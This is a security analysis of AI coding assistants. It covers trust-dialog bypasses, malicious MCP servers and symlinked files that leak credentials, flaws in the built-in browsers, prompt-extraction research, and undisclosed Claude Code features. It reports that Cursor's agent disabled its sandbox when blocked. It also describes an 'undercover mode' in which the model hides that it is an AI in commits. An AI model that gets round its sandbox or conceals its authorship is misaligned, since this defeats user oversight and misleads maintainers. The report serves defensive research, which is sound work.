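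Even an ordinary-looking setting can cause code to run. Datadog Security Labs found that a project's settings could change where Claude Code looks for programs. Claude Code runs git automatically at start-up, so the changed setting could make it run a file from the repository instead.

Datadog also tested Codex. After the user trusts a project, Codex loads the project's configuration and starts any enabled local MCP server it defines. In the test, a server script from the repository ran before the first prompt. Codex is stricter about hooks and skips a project's hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition. But the review doesn't cover the contents of any script the hook runs, so a harmless-looking definition can point to a harmful file.

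Gemini CLI scans a project folder before asking the user whether to trust it. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the dialog lists what the scan found, such as custom commands and MCP servers. Mintlify's *Trusted Folders* adds hooks and skills to that list. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent folder or decline. If they decline, Gemini CLI runs in a restricted "safe mode". Inventive HQ notes that the read-only Plan mode still works there, so a user can inspect a project without trusting it.

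These protections apply only when the feature is on. A copy of Google's *Trusted Folders* packaged with a program derived from Gemini CLI describes the feature as off by default, and Inventive HQ explains that every folder then counts as trusted. If the user's code editor reports its own trust decision, that decision overrides Gemini CLI's.

Pi is harder to compare because Adversa AI, the security company behind the main study of trust dialogs, didn't test it. Barbaste and colleagues say everything in Pi is an extension. Pi has no built-in permission prompts or sandbox, so it would have nothing to contain a malicious extension loaded from a project. Its code is public, so it is possible to check whether the user is asked before such an extension loads.

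Trust can also apply to projects that the user has never seen. If someone trusts a parent folder in Gemini CLI, every repository they later download into it is trusted too. Tomer Niv of the security company Tego AI says that projects in Claude Code can also inherit trust from a parent folder. Claude Code makes an exception for the home folder, where trust lasts only for the current session, presumably so that users don't permanently trust all their files with one click.

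### Code that ran before the question

A trust prompt is useful only if the project can't take effect before the user answers. Claude Code has had several flaws that let a project take effect too early. *TrustFall* (Utevsky, Adversa AI, May 2026) describes one from October 2025, in which a project's MCP servers could start before the prompt appeared. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111 by making the servers wait.

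In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a project could suppress the trust dialog. *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) explains that Claude Code read the project's settings before checking whether the user trusted the folder, and the check passed if those settings selected `bypassPermissions`. Thirty-seven days later, Anthropic disclosed another bypass that involved a crafted file in the repository. Both flaws had a severity score of 7.7 out of 10.

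A program has to read some configuration before it can display anything, so it can easily load the project's files too early. Liu and colleagues' study of the March source identified this as a general weakness. According to Agent Workspace's *CVE* (2026), they found that plugins, MCP servers, hooks and skill files could run code during start-up, before the trust dialog. *CVE* links four patched flaws to this cause.

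Anthropic accepted these flaws as vulnerabilities because the project acted before the user had agreed to anything. It has mostly not treated what a project does after the user accepts as a vulnerability.

### What TrustFall found

Utevsky tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, a repository could define an MCP server that started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, without a request to the model or another question to the user. All four prompts had "yes" or "trust" selected by default, so the user could accept by pressing Enter.

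| Assistant | Dialog text refers to MCP | Dialog lists each server | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Utevsky examined Claude Code most closely, using version 2.1.129. Before version 2.1, its trust dialog warned that the project's MCP file could execute code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder with MCP disabled, or refuse. Anthropic replaced this with a "Quick safety check", which asks whether the user created or trusts the project, and removed the middle option. According to the new text, Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". An MCP server can also read files outside the project folder, including login keys and other projects' source code.

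Claude Code's separate approval prompt for MCP servers didn't help, because the project's settings file could approve the project's own servers. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves all of them, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves those it names. The file could also set `permissions.allow`, which can approve an MCP tool call in advance, although the model still has to make the call.

Utevsky contrasts this with `bypassPermissions`. When a project requested that mode, the version he tested showed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default. He considers the MCP settings more dangerous because the server starts regardless of what the model does. He is right that it does, but the possible damage is similar, since a model in `bypassPermissions` can also run commands with the user's full access. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the second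 warning was an additional layer of defence.

Codex wasn't among the four assistants, but Utevsky hadn't tested it. Datadog later found that Codex also starts a trusted project's MCP servers automatically. Vaughan (2026), in *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, had earlier taken Codex's absence from the list to mean that it was unaffected. In August, Vaughan (2026), in *Before the First Prompt*, used Datadog's work to warn that a malicious server in Codex could read the files and environment variables available to the Codex process and, unless something outside Codex blocks it, use the network.

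Utevsky wants Claude Code to ignore the three settings when they come from inside a project. Users or their companies could still set them elsewhere. The restriction would also have to cover `.claude/settings.local.json`, because a repository can include that file even though it is meant for one developer's private settings, and it takes priority over the shared project file. Utevsky also recommends a separate MCP dialog that defaults to "no" and requires approval for each new server.

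Companies can already disable automatic approval through managed settings, which a project can't override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said he hadn't often seen companies do this, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

### Build servers have nobody to ask

Anthropic documents that Claude Code skips trust verification when run non-interactively with the `-p` option. Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code on a build server, has no terminal to show the trust dialog. The action also enables project MCP servers automatically, so including the file that defines them in a repository is enough to enable them.

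This matters most for pull requests, because an outside contributor can add an MCP server to the proposed change. If the build server runs Claude Code on that branch before anyone has reviewed it, the MCP server starts with access to any credentials the job has. Utevsky demonstrated this in Adversa AI's repository. His test MCP server sent the job's environment variables, including a fake secret he had planted, to an address he controlled.

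Anthropic says the user consents by accepting the dialog, but no dialog appears here. If the person who set up the job consented, they did so before the contributor wrote the file. Utevsky advises teams to run Claude Code only on reviewed code and to keep production credentials off any machine that runs it on pull requests.

Google has changed Gemini CLI so that headless runs no longer trust the project folder automatically. According to the advisory text in Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, they now need explicit trust before they load files such as `.env`. Jobs that relied on the old behaviour run without their project settings until someone updates them. This is inconvenient, but the job's maintainer must now decide whether its input deserves trust.

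### A linked file in the instructions

A project's instructions can expose private data even if no program from the project runs. Tego AI (2026) reported in July that CLAUDE.md could import a symbolic link to a file outside the project. Claude Code followed the link at start-up and put the file's contents into its first request to the model. The user saw no tool call and no warning beyond the usual trust prompt.

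Claude Code has a dialog for files outside the project, but it didn't appear in this case. The check looked at the link's name, which was inside the project, while the operating system opened the link's target, which was outside. Anthropic had already fixed the same mistake twice in the permission system, but neither fix covered the separate code that loads instructions at start-up.

Tego AI writes in its headline that the link sends files "to attackers", which goes further than the main finding. By default, the request goes to the model provider, so the attacker receives the file only if something also redirects the request. Tego AI writes that a project's settings file can do this, and that the redirection was already known. However, Utevsky lists a January 2026 fix that blocked project settings from redirecting requests. Both could be right if the fix stopped redirection only before the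 user accepts the trust prompt, but the two accounts don't establish whether it did.

Even without redirection, a private file leaves the computer without the user's knowledge. The repository's author must guess the file's location, which is easiest on build servers and standard company machines, where folders are predictable. Tego AI reported the problem through HackerOne, a service for submitting security flaws. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", on the grounds that the user had trusted the folder.

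Adversa AI found a related problem in the four TrustFall assistants and in Grok Build. The user saw a request to approve what looked like an ordinary file copy, but a symbolic link sent the copy into the assistant's configuration, where it could enable a malicious MCP server. The attack works even if the repository has no harmful settings when the user first trusts it, so inspecting the settings beforehand wouldn't reveal it.

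### Built-in browsers in five products

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security published a study of the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. These browsers let an assistant preview a website it is building. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that each vendor had loosened at least one normal browser restriction to make this work.

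An ordinary browser doesn't let a web page run commands on the computer or choose the text in the address bar. It also stops a page saved on the disk from reading the user's other files. The researchers got past at least one of these restrictions in every product.

| Product | What failed | Vendor's response by 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button | Fixed on 1 October, without replying to the researchers |
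| GitHub Copilot | The app let a page supply its own address and checked only the format | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever reported it |
| Claude Desktop | The folder limit covered the page but not its background scripts | Anthropic declined Forever's report |
| VS Code | The folder limit covered the page but not its background scripts | Microsoft declined the report, no fix |
| Codex | Local pages had no folder limit | No reply since 27 July, no fix |

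In the last three products, a developer who asked the assistant to set up a malicious project and then clicked a link to a local page could have files stolen from anywhere on the disk. In Forever's test, the page collected login keys, `.env` files and npm access tokens, and sent them out. Help Net Security lists only Codex and VS Code as still vulnerable, which suggests that Anthropic has fixed Claude Desktop.

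The Cursor attack worked differently and wasn't reliable, because it depended on the model following the hidden command. The user also had to approve the command, which took one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though the page hadn't told it to. As with a refused tool call in Claude Code, the model treated the block as an obstacle to the task.

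### Whether accepting trust settles the matter

Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary for a project's configuration. It treats a project running code before the user accepts the prompt as a vulnerability. Once the user accepts, Anthropic considers them to have agreed to let the project read, edit and execute. Microsoft also cited its trust prompt when it declined Forever's report.

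There is a good argument for this position. Developers usually trust a project so they can build and test it, and its tests can already run whatever code the author put in them. An attacker who can't use an MCP server could put the same code in a test script. Vendors also need some point after which a project's tools simply work, or developers would have to approve every part of every project.

But the argument is weaker for someone who opens an unfamiliar repository only to ask the assistant what the code does, and who may not plan to run any of it. Even for a developer who runs the tests, an MCP server can have more access than the tests. Codex runs test commands in its sandbox by default but starts local MCP servers outside it.

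Utevsky and Niv accept that Anthropic may decide where its boundary lies, but they object that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Claude Code's older dialog supports this criticism, since it had a warning about the MCP file and an option to disable MCP while trusting everything else. Anthropic could restore that warning without changing its security model.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the Forever study, goes further. He told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'" and the prompt gives "zero protection". He gives no figures, and Gemini CLI's Plan mode shows that an assistant can still be useful without trust. But he is probably right that most people accept. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command that the prompt displayed, and Claude Code's trust dialog doesn't even show what will run. (The researchers'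 companies sell or promote security work, so they have a commercial interest in alarming findings, although the vendors mostly dispute the classification and not the behaviour.)

The vendors' position fits TrustFall better than it fits the browser and linked-file cases. VS Code and Claude Desktop already limited local pages to the project folder, and Claude Code already warned about files outside it. These checks would have little purpose if trusting a folder meant granting access to the whole disk. When a background script or a link gets around such a check, the product has failed to enforce a limit its developers chose.

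Anthropic's decisions also look inconsistent. It declined the browser report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted a similar one that Noma Security filed the next day. Noma's report may have contained evidence or an attack that Forever's lacked, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic judged the same flaw differently. Still, its acceptance of Noma's report shows that a trust prompt didn't automatically rule out a report.

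### What the source code adds to these tests

Testing from outside can show that a project file takes effect before the trust decision. It is much harder to show by testing that no file does, because a tester would have to try every kind of file and every way of starting the program. With the source code, a researcher can find each place where the harness reads a project file or starts a program, then check whether the trust decision comes first. Liu and colleagues' finding about start-up order is useful because it connects flaws that outsiders had reported separately and suggests where similar ones might be.

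The linked-file flaw is another example. A tester who confirmed Anthropic's earlier fixes would have found that the permission system handled links correctly. But someone reading the code could search for every function that opens a project file and notice that the start-up loader opens files by a different route. Anthropic's engineers could do the same search whenever they fix a flaw of this kind.

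Outsiders can check Claude Code's source only in the exposed version 2.1.88. That version came after the March fix for the skipped dialog and before the version Utevsky tested, so it is a reasonable place to look for the cause of TrustFall. Codex's current code is public, so a team can check which project files Codex loads once a folder is trusted, and whether changing a script behind an approved hook would trigger another review.

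## What the system prompts say and how they are assembled

Once a user trusts a project, the assistant adds the project's instruction file to a prompt that is mostly the vendor's own text. Pi's system prompt is 30 to 40 lines long. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) measured three longer ones as they stood in February 2026: 245 lines for Gemini CLI with every optional part switched on, 298 for Codex and 1,490 for Claude Code. The Claude Code figure includes the descriptions of more than 15 tools.

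### Fixed text first, changing text last

Claude Code assembles its prompt from many pieces of text instead of keeping it in a single file. Piebald's *claude code system prompts*, a public list that a script extracts from each release, lists more than 110 pieces for version 2.1.114 of April 2026. Some are tool descriptions or prompts for subagents, and Claude Code adds many others only under certain settings. According to *Identity and Introduction*, a page of notes on the recovered source, Claude Code also uses different opening lines when it runs inside Anthropic's developer kit.

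Barbaste and colleagues found in the March source that Claude Code assembles its main prompt from 12 to 15 named sections. A marker called `SYSTEM_PROMPT_DYNAMIC_BOUNDARY` separates the fixed sections from those computed for each session. The fixed sections come first and cover the assistant's identity, general rules, how to approach tasks, how to use tools, and tone. The computed sections include saved memories, a description of the environment, instructions from MCP servers, and the user's language.

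This order saves computation. The harness resends the whole prompt in every round of the loop, but the provider can store the results of processing it and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The model has to process everything after the first difference again. If the prompt began with the name of the current folder, two projects could share none of the stored results. Claude Code puts such details after the marker, so it can mark the long fixed part for reuse across sessions.

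Codex applies the same principle to the whole conversation, so each new request starts with the exact text of the previous one. If the user changes the sandbox setting halfway through, Codex leaves the old description in place and adds a message with the new limits at the end, as Bolin explains. The model then has two descriptions and must go by the later one, although the operating system enforces the new setting whichever one it follows. An early version of Codex broke the match between requests by listing MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which forced the model to process the same prompt again. Hermes puts the date in its prompt but not the time, which would change more often.

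Some assistants also change the prompt to suit the model. OpenCode has nine base prompts and picks one by looking for a word such as `claude` or `gemini` in the model's name, so a quotation from "the OpenCode prompt" is incomplete without the name of the model. Hermes sends GPT, Gemini, Grok and several other models its strictest instructions about using tools, but never sends them to Claude. In code comments, its developers cite failures they saw in particular models.

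Pi builds its prompt with about 170 lines of code. The prompt contains a short introduction, the available tools, a few guidelines from those tools, the project's instructions, a list of skills, the date and the current folder. Removing a tool also removes its guidelines. The user decides nearly all other policy.

Pi can also present itself as Claude Code. When someone signs in with a Claude subscription, Pi opens its prompt with "You are Claude Code" and capitalises its tool names as Claude Code does, so that it can use the subscription. A recorded prompt with that opening may therefore not have come from Claude Code.

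### Codex gets its prompts from a server

When Mason studied Codex in February, he read its prompt in a text file in the public repository. Such files were still there in July, but Barbaste and colleagues found that the code no longer used them.

The text that Codex now refreshes from OpenAI's server is part of the `models.json` catalogue, where each model's entry has a `base_instructions` field. Codex also fills in a placeholder for the personality the user has chosen, such as "friendly" or "pragmatic".

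Anyone who reads only the repository might now quote one of the old prompt files, which look authoritative but have no effect, or the bundled copy of the catalogue, which OpenAI may since have replaced. A commit identifier therefore no longer determines the exact prompt, and a change to the prompt might not appear in the repository's history.

OpenAI can use the catalogue to change the prompt's wording, a model's reasoning levels, its tool modes and the version of the tools for running several agents. Barbaste and colleagues don't list the sandbox or the command rules among these settings.

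A developer can still record the prompt that Codex sends. In January, the `model_instructions_file` setting also let users supply their own text, which took priority over the model's standard instructions. If the setting still works, a researcher could use it to keep the prompt the same from day to day.

Mistral Vibe has a milder version of the problem. Its prompts are text files in the repository, but an outside service for running experiments selects which variant each user gets, so a reader can't tell from the repository which one a particular user has.

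### Shared instructions and contradictions

Six of the eleven prompts that Barbaste and colleagues compared tell the model not to do more than the user asked. Claude Code's prompt includes "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked", and Mistral Vibe's includes "When fixing X, leave Y alone." The OpenHands prompt forbids leaving several versions of a file in the project with names like `file_fix.py` and `file_simple.py`. Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 included "Do not attempt to fix unrelated bugs", but OpenAI dropped this instruction from the prompts for later models.

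Some of the agreement among the six assistants comes from copying. Several of OpenCode's prompts contain Claude Code's emoji rule word for word, and its default prompt includes other text from early versions of Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues consider the assistants independently developed and take the agreement as a sign that their makers faced the same problem, which is probably true in part.

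Three of the prompts require the model to read a file before changing it. Claude Code's prompt tells the model not to propose changes to code it hasn't read. Mistral Vibe's is stricter and forbids the model to edit a file in the same turn it first reads it. OpenCode puts the requirement in the description of its editing tool.

Much of the remaining text is about style. Nine prompts include instructions to keep answers short, and one of OpenCode's has an example in which a user asks what 2+2 is and the assistant replies "4". Mistral Vibe bans words such as "robust" and "elegant".

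Claude Code's prompt instructs the model to use the built-in tools instead of shell commands where it can, so that the user can follow the work more easily. This instruction can also affect security, because a model that follows it reads most files through a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover.

With so much text, some instructions conflict. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and found 21 places where they overlapped or clashed. The four he considers critical involve TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. The general instructions are to "ALWAYS use" it, but those for commits and pull requests are to "NEVER use" it. The rule about reading before editing appears in three places with slightly different wording, so an engineer who changes one could easily miss the others. Mason judged that a simple program could have caught 20 of the 21.

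"Critical" seems too strong for the TodoWrite conflict. A person would probably read the rule about commits as an exception to the general rule, and a model may do the same. Mason analysed the text but didn't measure which instruction Claude follows. He also had language models look for anything interesting in the three prompts, which produced 152 further findings. In October 2026 he added a correction saying he had no record of a person checking each one. The 21 conflicts, which he labelled by hand, are better evidence.

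### How the ban on unrequested commits broke up

According to Barbaste and colleagues, every prompt that mentioned git in April 2026 forbade the assistant to commit changes without being asked. By July, the prompts differed on this rule.

| Prompt | Commits that the user didn't ask for |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (March source) | Forbidden |
| OpenCode | Forbidden |
| Hermes | Forbidden, as are pushing and rewriting history |
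| Codex, for GPT-5.2 | Forbidden |
| Codex, for GPT-5.6 | No mention of commits |
| Mistral Vibe | Ban removed, with instructions on how to commit |
| OpenHands | No ban, but pushes and pull requests need the user's request |

The agreement in April was incomplete, because OpenHands never had such a ban, according to the July edition. The entry for Claude Code comes from the March source, so it can't show whether Anthropic kept the rule until July. The clear changes are at Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral deleted a rule headed "Never Commit" and wrote in its changelog that it had "loosened" the constraint. Its prompt now requires the assistant to sign its commits as a co-author.

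Barbaste and colleagues give two accounts of what replaced the rule in Codex. In one passage, they write that a feature flag, `codex_git_commit`, now governs commits. In a later, more detailed passage, they write that the flag only affected how Codex credited its commits, and that nothing used it by July. If the later passage is right, OpenAI removed the instruction without adding a check to the harness to replace it.

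They suggest that vendors remove such rules as models learn the behaviour in training. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) makes the same guess about instructions that Anthropic dropped in September 2025. This is plausible, but the harness's source code can't show what a model learned in training. The same release of Claude Code also made the git rules stricter. In the comparison, version 1's only git rule was a ban on changing git's configuration. Version 2.0 added bans on destructive commands, skipped hooks, forced pushes to the main branch and unrequested commits. According to the page, these look like responses to real incidents.

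The missing rule probably matters little for Codex users who keep the default sandbox, which stops a commit from finishing without approval. Users who have given Codex full access don't have that protection, and neither do users of Mistral Vibe's `auto-approve` profile.

Barbaste and colleagues add that none of the prompts permits the assistant to push changes or rewrite history on its own. This doesn't mean that every prompt forbids these actions, since some may not mention them.

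### Instructions with and without code behind them

Reading the prompt isn't enough to learn what a coding assistant enforces. According to its description, OpenCode's editing tool returns an error if the model hasn't read the file first, but no code raises that error. The description may still work most of the time, because a model that follows it will read the file first. If the model doesn't, the edit can go ahead, and neither the model nor the user gets a warning.

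Hermes's prompt forbids the model to invent results, and its harness supports this instruction with a check in code. If the model changes code files during a turn and tries to finish without then testing or otherwise verifying them, the harness rejects the final answer and continues the loop. This makes verification harder to skip, although the model could still misreport the result.

Prompt injection is harder to handle this way. Mistral Vibe's prompt ranks seven sources of instructions. Critical rules come first, followed by the user's request, the project's instruction file, the user's own instruction file, the prompt's defaults, and skills and MCP servers. Outside data comes last, and the model is supposed to treat it only as data. But as with Codex's message roles, only the model applies the ranking. The order also means that when a user opens a stranger's repository, the stranger's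 instruction file outranks the user's own.

Liu and colleagues point out that Claude Code runs the model's reasoning and the harness's enforcement in separate code, so a manipulated model can't override a deny rule. But an instruction not to cause some kind of damage can cover commands that nobody thought to list, so there is good reason to have both deny rules and instructions.

### What "Just Ask" obtained by asking

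Researchers can also get a prompt by asking the assistant for it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code to show its system prompt so that they could compare it with those of its subagents, and it did so immediately. The subagents refused at first but complied when the researchers had Claude Code try more persuasive approaches.

The paper's introduction gives the length of Claude Code's own prompt as 6,973 tokens, but its appendix shows that this is the total for five agents, with 1,707 from the main agent. Mason's copy of Claude Code's prompt, including the tool descriptions, had 78,000 characters, or very roughly 20,000 tokens. The main agent's answer therefore left out much of what Claude Code sends to the model.

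Zheng and colleagues built a system that chooses among 28 ways of asking a model for its system prompt and favours those that have worked before. They tried it on 41 models and counted an attempt as a success if different ways of asking produced similar answers. All 41 models passed at the threshold they chose, a score of 0.7, but fewer than half would have passed at 0.85.

This is weak evidence that they recovered 41 real prompts. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and 11 of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer. Zheng and colleagues also reached the models through a general programming interface, where a model may have no hidden prompt from its vendor and could instead be consistently describing habits from its training. The researchers graded only 2% of the results as word for word, and 68% as containing little beyond a basic identity and general guidelines.

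The results for coding assistants are stronger because they can be checked against other copies of the prompts. For Claude Code, the researchers compared the Explore subagent's answer with text that Piebald had extracted from the npm package, and it scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. They used the public source code to check the other two, and their system scored 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex. If they tested Codex after OpenAI had moved its prompts to a server, the prompts in the public code may have been out of date.

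The method turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its general meaning. The scores therefore don't measure how much of the text is correct, and two prompts could score highly even if one lacked an important exception. The lengths provide another rough check.

| Claude Code subagent | Tokens obtained by asking, January 2026 | Tokens in Piebald's list, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
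| Explore | 439 | 494 |
| Plan | 638 | 636 |
| General-purpose | 2,181 | 285 |

Explore and Plan, the two subagents that Zheng and colleagues compared with the package, match well. The general-purpose agent's answer was more than seven times as long as the extracted prompt. The answer may have included tool descriptions, or Anthropic may have shortened the prompt between January and April, so the difference doesn't prove that the model made anything up, but anyone quoting the answer would need to check it first.

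*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* gives good support for one part of the answers. The subagent for shell commands reported rules against changing git's configuration, running destructive commands without a request, skipping hooks and force-pushing to the main branch, and the document lists the same four rules in the same order.

Piebald's list contains the exact strings in the program, but Claude Code fills in some details when it runs and doesn't send every string in every session. Comparing versions helps show when a rule changed. Zechner (2025) began tracking Claude Code's prompts this way in *cchistory* because he had noticed that prompt changes affected how Claude Code used its tools.

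Zheng and colleagues also tested whether instructions in a system prompt can prevent its extraction. An instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the extracted text's similarity to the original by only 6% on average, and a detailed description of known extraction techniques reduced it by 18.4%. Vendors would be unwise to put anything that must stay secret in a prompt.

### Whether any of the prompts refuses harmful requests

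According to *Just Ask*, Claude Code's main prompt contains a security policy. The policy allows authorised security testing and "capture the flag" contests, in which people practise breaking into systems, but prohibits destructive techniques, denial-of-service attacks and attacks on the software supply chain. However, Barbaste and colleagues report "no policy-level refusal language anywhere" in the eleven prompts, including Claude Code's.

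The exposed source code confirms the model's account of its own instructions. A copy of the code, *source dump of claude code*, contains a text named `CYBER_RISK_INSTRUCTION`. It includes the words "Refuse requests for destructive techniques, DoS attacks, mass targeting, supply chain compromise" and also covers evading detection for malicious purposes. *Identity and Introduction* shows the same text near the top of the assembled prompt, so it was in use.

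The policy was in the system prompt before and after the March exposure. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy captured on 9 December 2025, has the same sentence and adds that tools with both harmful and legitimate uses need a clear context of authorisation, such as a commissioned security test. Mason found the security policy twice, word for word, in the February version. Piebald's list for 17 April still includes a 98-token section on malicious activities.

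An earlier prompt, reproduced in *system workflow.prompt*, was stricter: "Assist with defensive security tasks only." Under that wording, Claude Code should have refused to write an attack program even for a company testing its own systems. The later version allows such work if the authorisation is clear.

Barbaste and colleagues' finding is therefore wrong for Claude Code, though it may hold for the other ten prompts. They describe the missing language as an instruction to refuse a request and explain why, and Claude Code's text doesn't ask for an explanation. But even with this narrow definition, they are wrong to conclude more broadly that the prompts leave protection against misuse entirely to the model and its provider.

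They may have missed the policy because its text is in a separate constant that other files can import. Someone who reads only the code that assembles the prompt might see the constant's name but not its content. OpenCode's default prompt contains a related fragment that limits refusals to one or two sentences but doesn't specify what to refuse. Barbaste and colleagues trace that wording to early Claude Code.

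In a comment above Claude Code's policy, Anthropic tells employees to contact its Safeguards team about any change to the wording, have the change evaluated and get explicit approval before adding it to the product. The comment also includes an instruction to Claude not to edit the file unless a user explicitly asks, presumably because Anthropic's engineers use Claude to work on Claude Code.

The policy is only an instruction in a program on the user's own computer, so someone determined to misuse Claude Code could remove it. The model's training and any filters on Anthropic's servers would still apply. Measuring how much the instruction adds to those protections would require experiments that send the same requests with and without it.

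## Features and data flows that users were not told about

The exposed Claude Code source also contains features that Anthropic had never announced. Some ran only for the company's staff and some did not run at all, but early reports often described them as things Claude Code was already doing to users. Anthropic's statement about the exposure covered the packaging error and customer data but not these features.

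### How to tell who had a feature

A feature flag is a condition around a piece of code. In simplified form:

```
if (feature('KAIROS')) {
    startBackgroundAgent()
}
```

According to *Inside Claude Code*, several of the undisclosed features are behind flags that were off in the published build. If Anthropic builds the program with the `KAIROS` flag off, the bundler can replace the condition that checks the flag with `false` and leave out the code that depends on it, but the source map still contains that code.

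Other conditions depend on who is using the program. The test `USER_TYPE === 'ant'` limits a feature to Anthropic's employees. A flag can also get its value from a server, which lets the vendor turn a feature on for only some users without a new release.

| Condition | Who has the feature | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Build-time flag, switched off | Nobody using that build | Search the shipped program for the feature's text |
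| Test for an employee | Staff | Read the condition in the source |
| Value from a server | Whoever the vendor selects | Observe a running copy or record its traffic |

Bundling preserves text such as prompts, so if a distinctive prompt appears in the recovered source but not in the program Anthropic shipped, the public didn't have that feature. Engineer's Codex counts 44 hidden flags and more than 20 unshipped features, but neither number is evidence of what any user was running.

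### Undercover mode

When an Anthropic employee uses Claude Code in a repository outside the company, the file `undercover.ts` (about 90 lines) instructs the model not to reveal that it is an AI or mention internal codenames, internal Slack channels or the name "Claude Code". The model must also leave out the "Co-Authored-By" line that would normally credit it in a commit. This mode switches on automatically, and employees have no setting that forces it off.

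*Inside Claude Code* describes a mode that lets the agent commit to public repositories without leaving a sign of its involvement. It doesn't mention that the mode was restricted to employees, so a reader could easily conclude that every customer's copy did this.

It suggests that Anthropic may want to test unannounced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing them. Engineer's Codex similarly suggests that the purpose is to keep codenames from leaking. Preventing leaks is a good reason to ban the codenames, but it doesn't explain why the model must hide that it is an AI, because "written with Claude" would reveal nothing about an unreleased model.

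Anthropic's undercover mode affects the maintainers of open-source projects. Some projects restrict AI-written contributions, and maintainers can't enforce those rules on commits that look entirely human. By contrast, Mistral's assistant now signs its commits. The source code doesn't show how many commits Anthropic's employees made in undercover mode.

### Decoy tools

Engineer's Codex found a request setting in Claude Code, `anti_distillation: ['fake_tools']`, that adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to the prompt. A competitor could record Claude Code sessions and use them for distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. A model trained on recordings that include the fake tools might learn to call tools that don't exist.

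A second mechanism, labelled `CONNECTOR_TEXT`, runs on Anthropic's servers. It withholds the text Claude writes between tool calls and returns a signed summary instead, so a recording of the traffic contains less of the original reasoning. This could also affect an honest user who makes such a recording to find out why the assistant did something.

Engineer's Codex reports that Claude Code sends the decoy setting, but the source code doesn't show how many requests carried it. The article also repeats an estimate that a determined team could get around both mechanisms within an hour. Decoys protect very little once a competitor can recognise and filter them out, so Anthropic had an obvious reason not to publish them.

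### KAIROS and other unreleased features

KAIROS would let Claude Code start tasks without waiting for a request. Every few seconds, the harness would prompt the model to decide whether anything was worth doing, and the model would either act or stay quiet. It could send notifications to the user's phone, deliver files it had made and follow pull requests on GitHub. A daily log would record the model's observations and actions, and the model couldn't erase the entries. A process called autoDream would use a subagent with limited tools to merge duplicate memories and remove contradictions.

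Engineer's Codex says that KAIROS sits behind feature flags, but describes it in the present tense as an agent that works all weekend after the user closes the laptop. No customer had this agent, because the flags were off in the public build. A program on a laptop stops when the laptop sleeps, so working through a weekend would require another machine. Engineer's Codex also calls the mode "fully built", which nobody can establish without running it.

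Releasing KAIROS would create a problem for the permission system. Auto mode's classifier evaluates an action largely by comparing it with what the user asked for, and when an assistant chooses its own tasks, there is no request to compare. Anthropic would need some other evidence of consent, such as a standing list of jobs the user has approved.

Two accounts of Buddy, an on-screen character, show how easily people can misjudge unreleased code. *Inside Claude Code* presumed that Anthropic wanted it to boost engagement. Engineer's Codex identified it as an April Fools' feature with 18 species and a 1% chance of a rare "shiny" one. The source code became public the day before April Fools' Day.

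### Rules and comments meant for staff

Some sections of the system prompt, including rules about response length, appear only in internal builds. Testing such rules on employees first is sensible, because a length limit might make the model omit something important. Anyone who copies the prompt from the March source without checking the condition around each section may mistake an internal instruction for one that customers received.

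Internal builds also have a feature called Magic Docs. An employee adds a `MAGIC DOC` header to a file, and a subagent updates the documentation in it when Claude Code is idle. The subagent can edit only that file.

Programmers' comments in the source are weaker evidence than the code, and some reports draw conclusions from them that they don't support. *Inside Claude Code* reports that version 8 of the unreleased model Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. It takes the increase as a sign that Anthropic had tuned the model to jump to conclusions. The two percentages don't show why the rate rose, and without knowing how they were measured, we can't compare them with figures for other models.

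Engineer's Codex also says that the source contains an announced launch window for another model, Numbat. The comment it quotes is only an instruction to remove a section "when we launch numbat" and gives no date.

### Built-in references to over 120 companies

In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched the source for names of companies and developer tools and found more than 120. They conclude that none of the references changes which tools Claude recommends. Most affect the display, web access or the data Anthropic collects.

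| Built-in list | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 489 names | Shortens their output on the screen |
| Connectors hosted through claude.ai | 6 services | Lets users connect without running an MCP server themselves |
| Preapproved websites | 88 | Lets Claude Code fetch pages without a URL from the user |
| Hosting environments | 29 labels | Tells Anthropic where the program is running |
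| Credential patterns | 36 rules | Recognises 23 families of secrets |
| API gateways | 7 | Identifies services that relay requests to the model |

Ong and Vikati write for companies that sell developer tools, and they treat each list as a competitive advantage. For example, when a listed tool searches a bug tracker, the user sees a one-line summary, while an unlisted tool may fill the screen with raw data. They think developers will stop using tools that clutter the screen, but they offer no usage data to support this.

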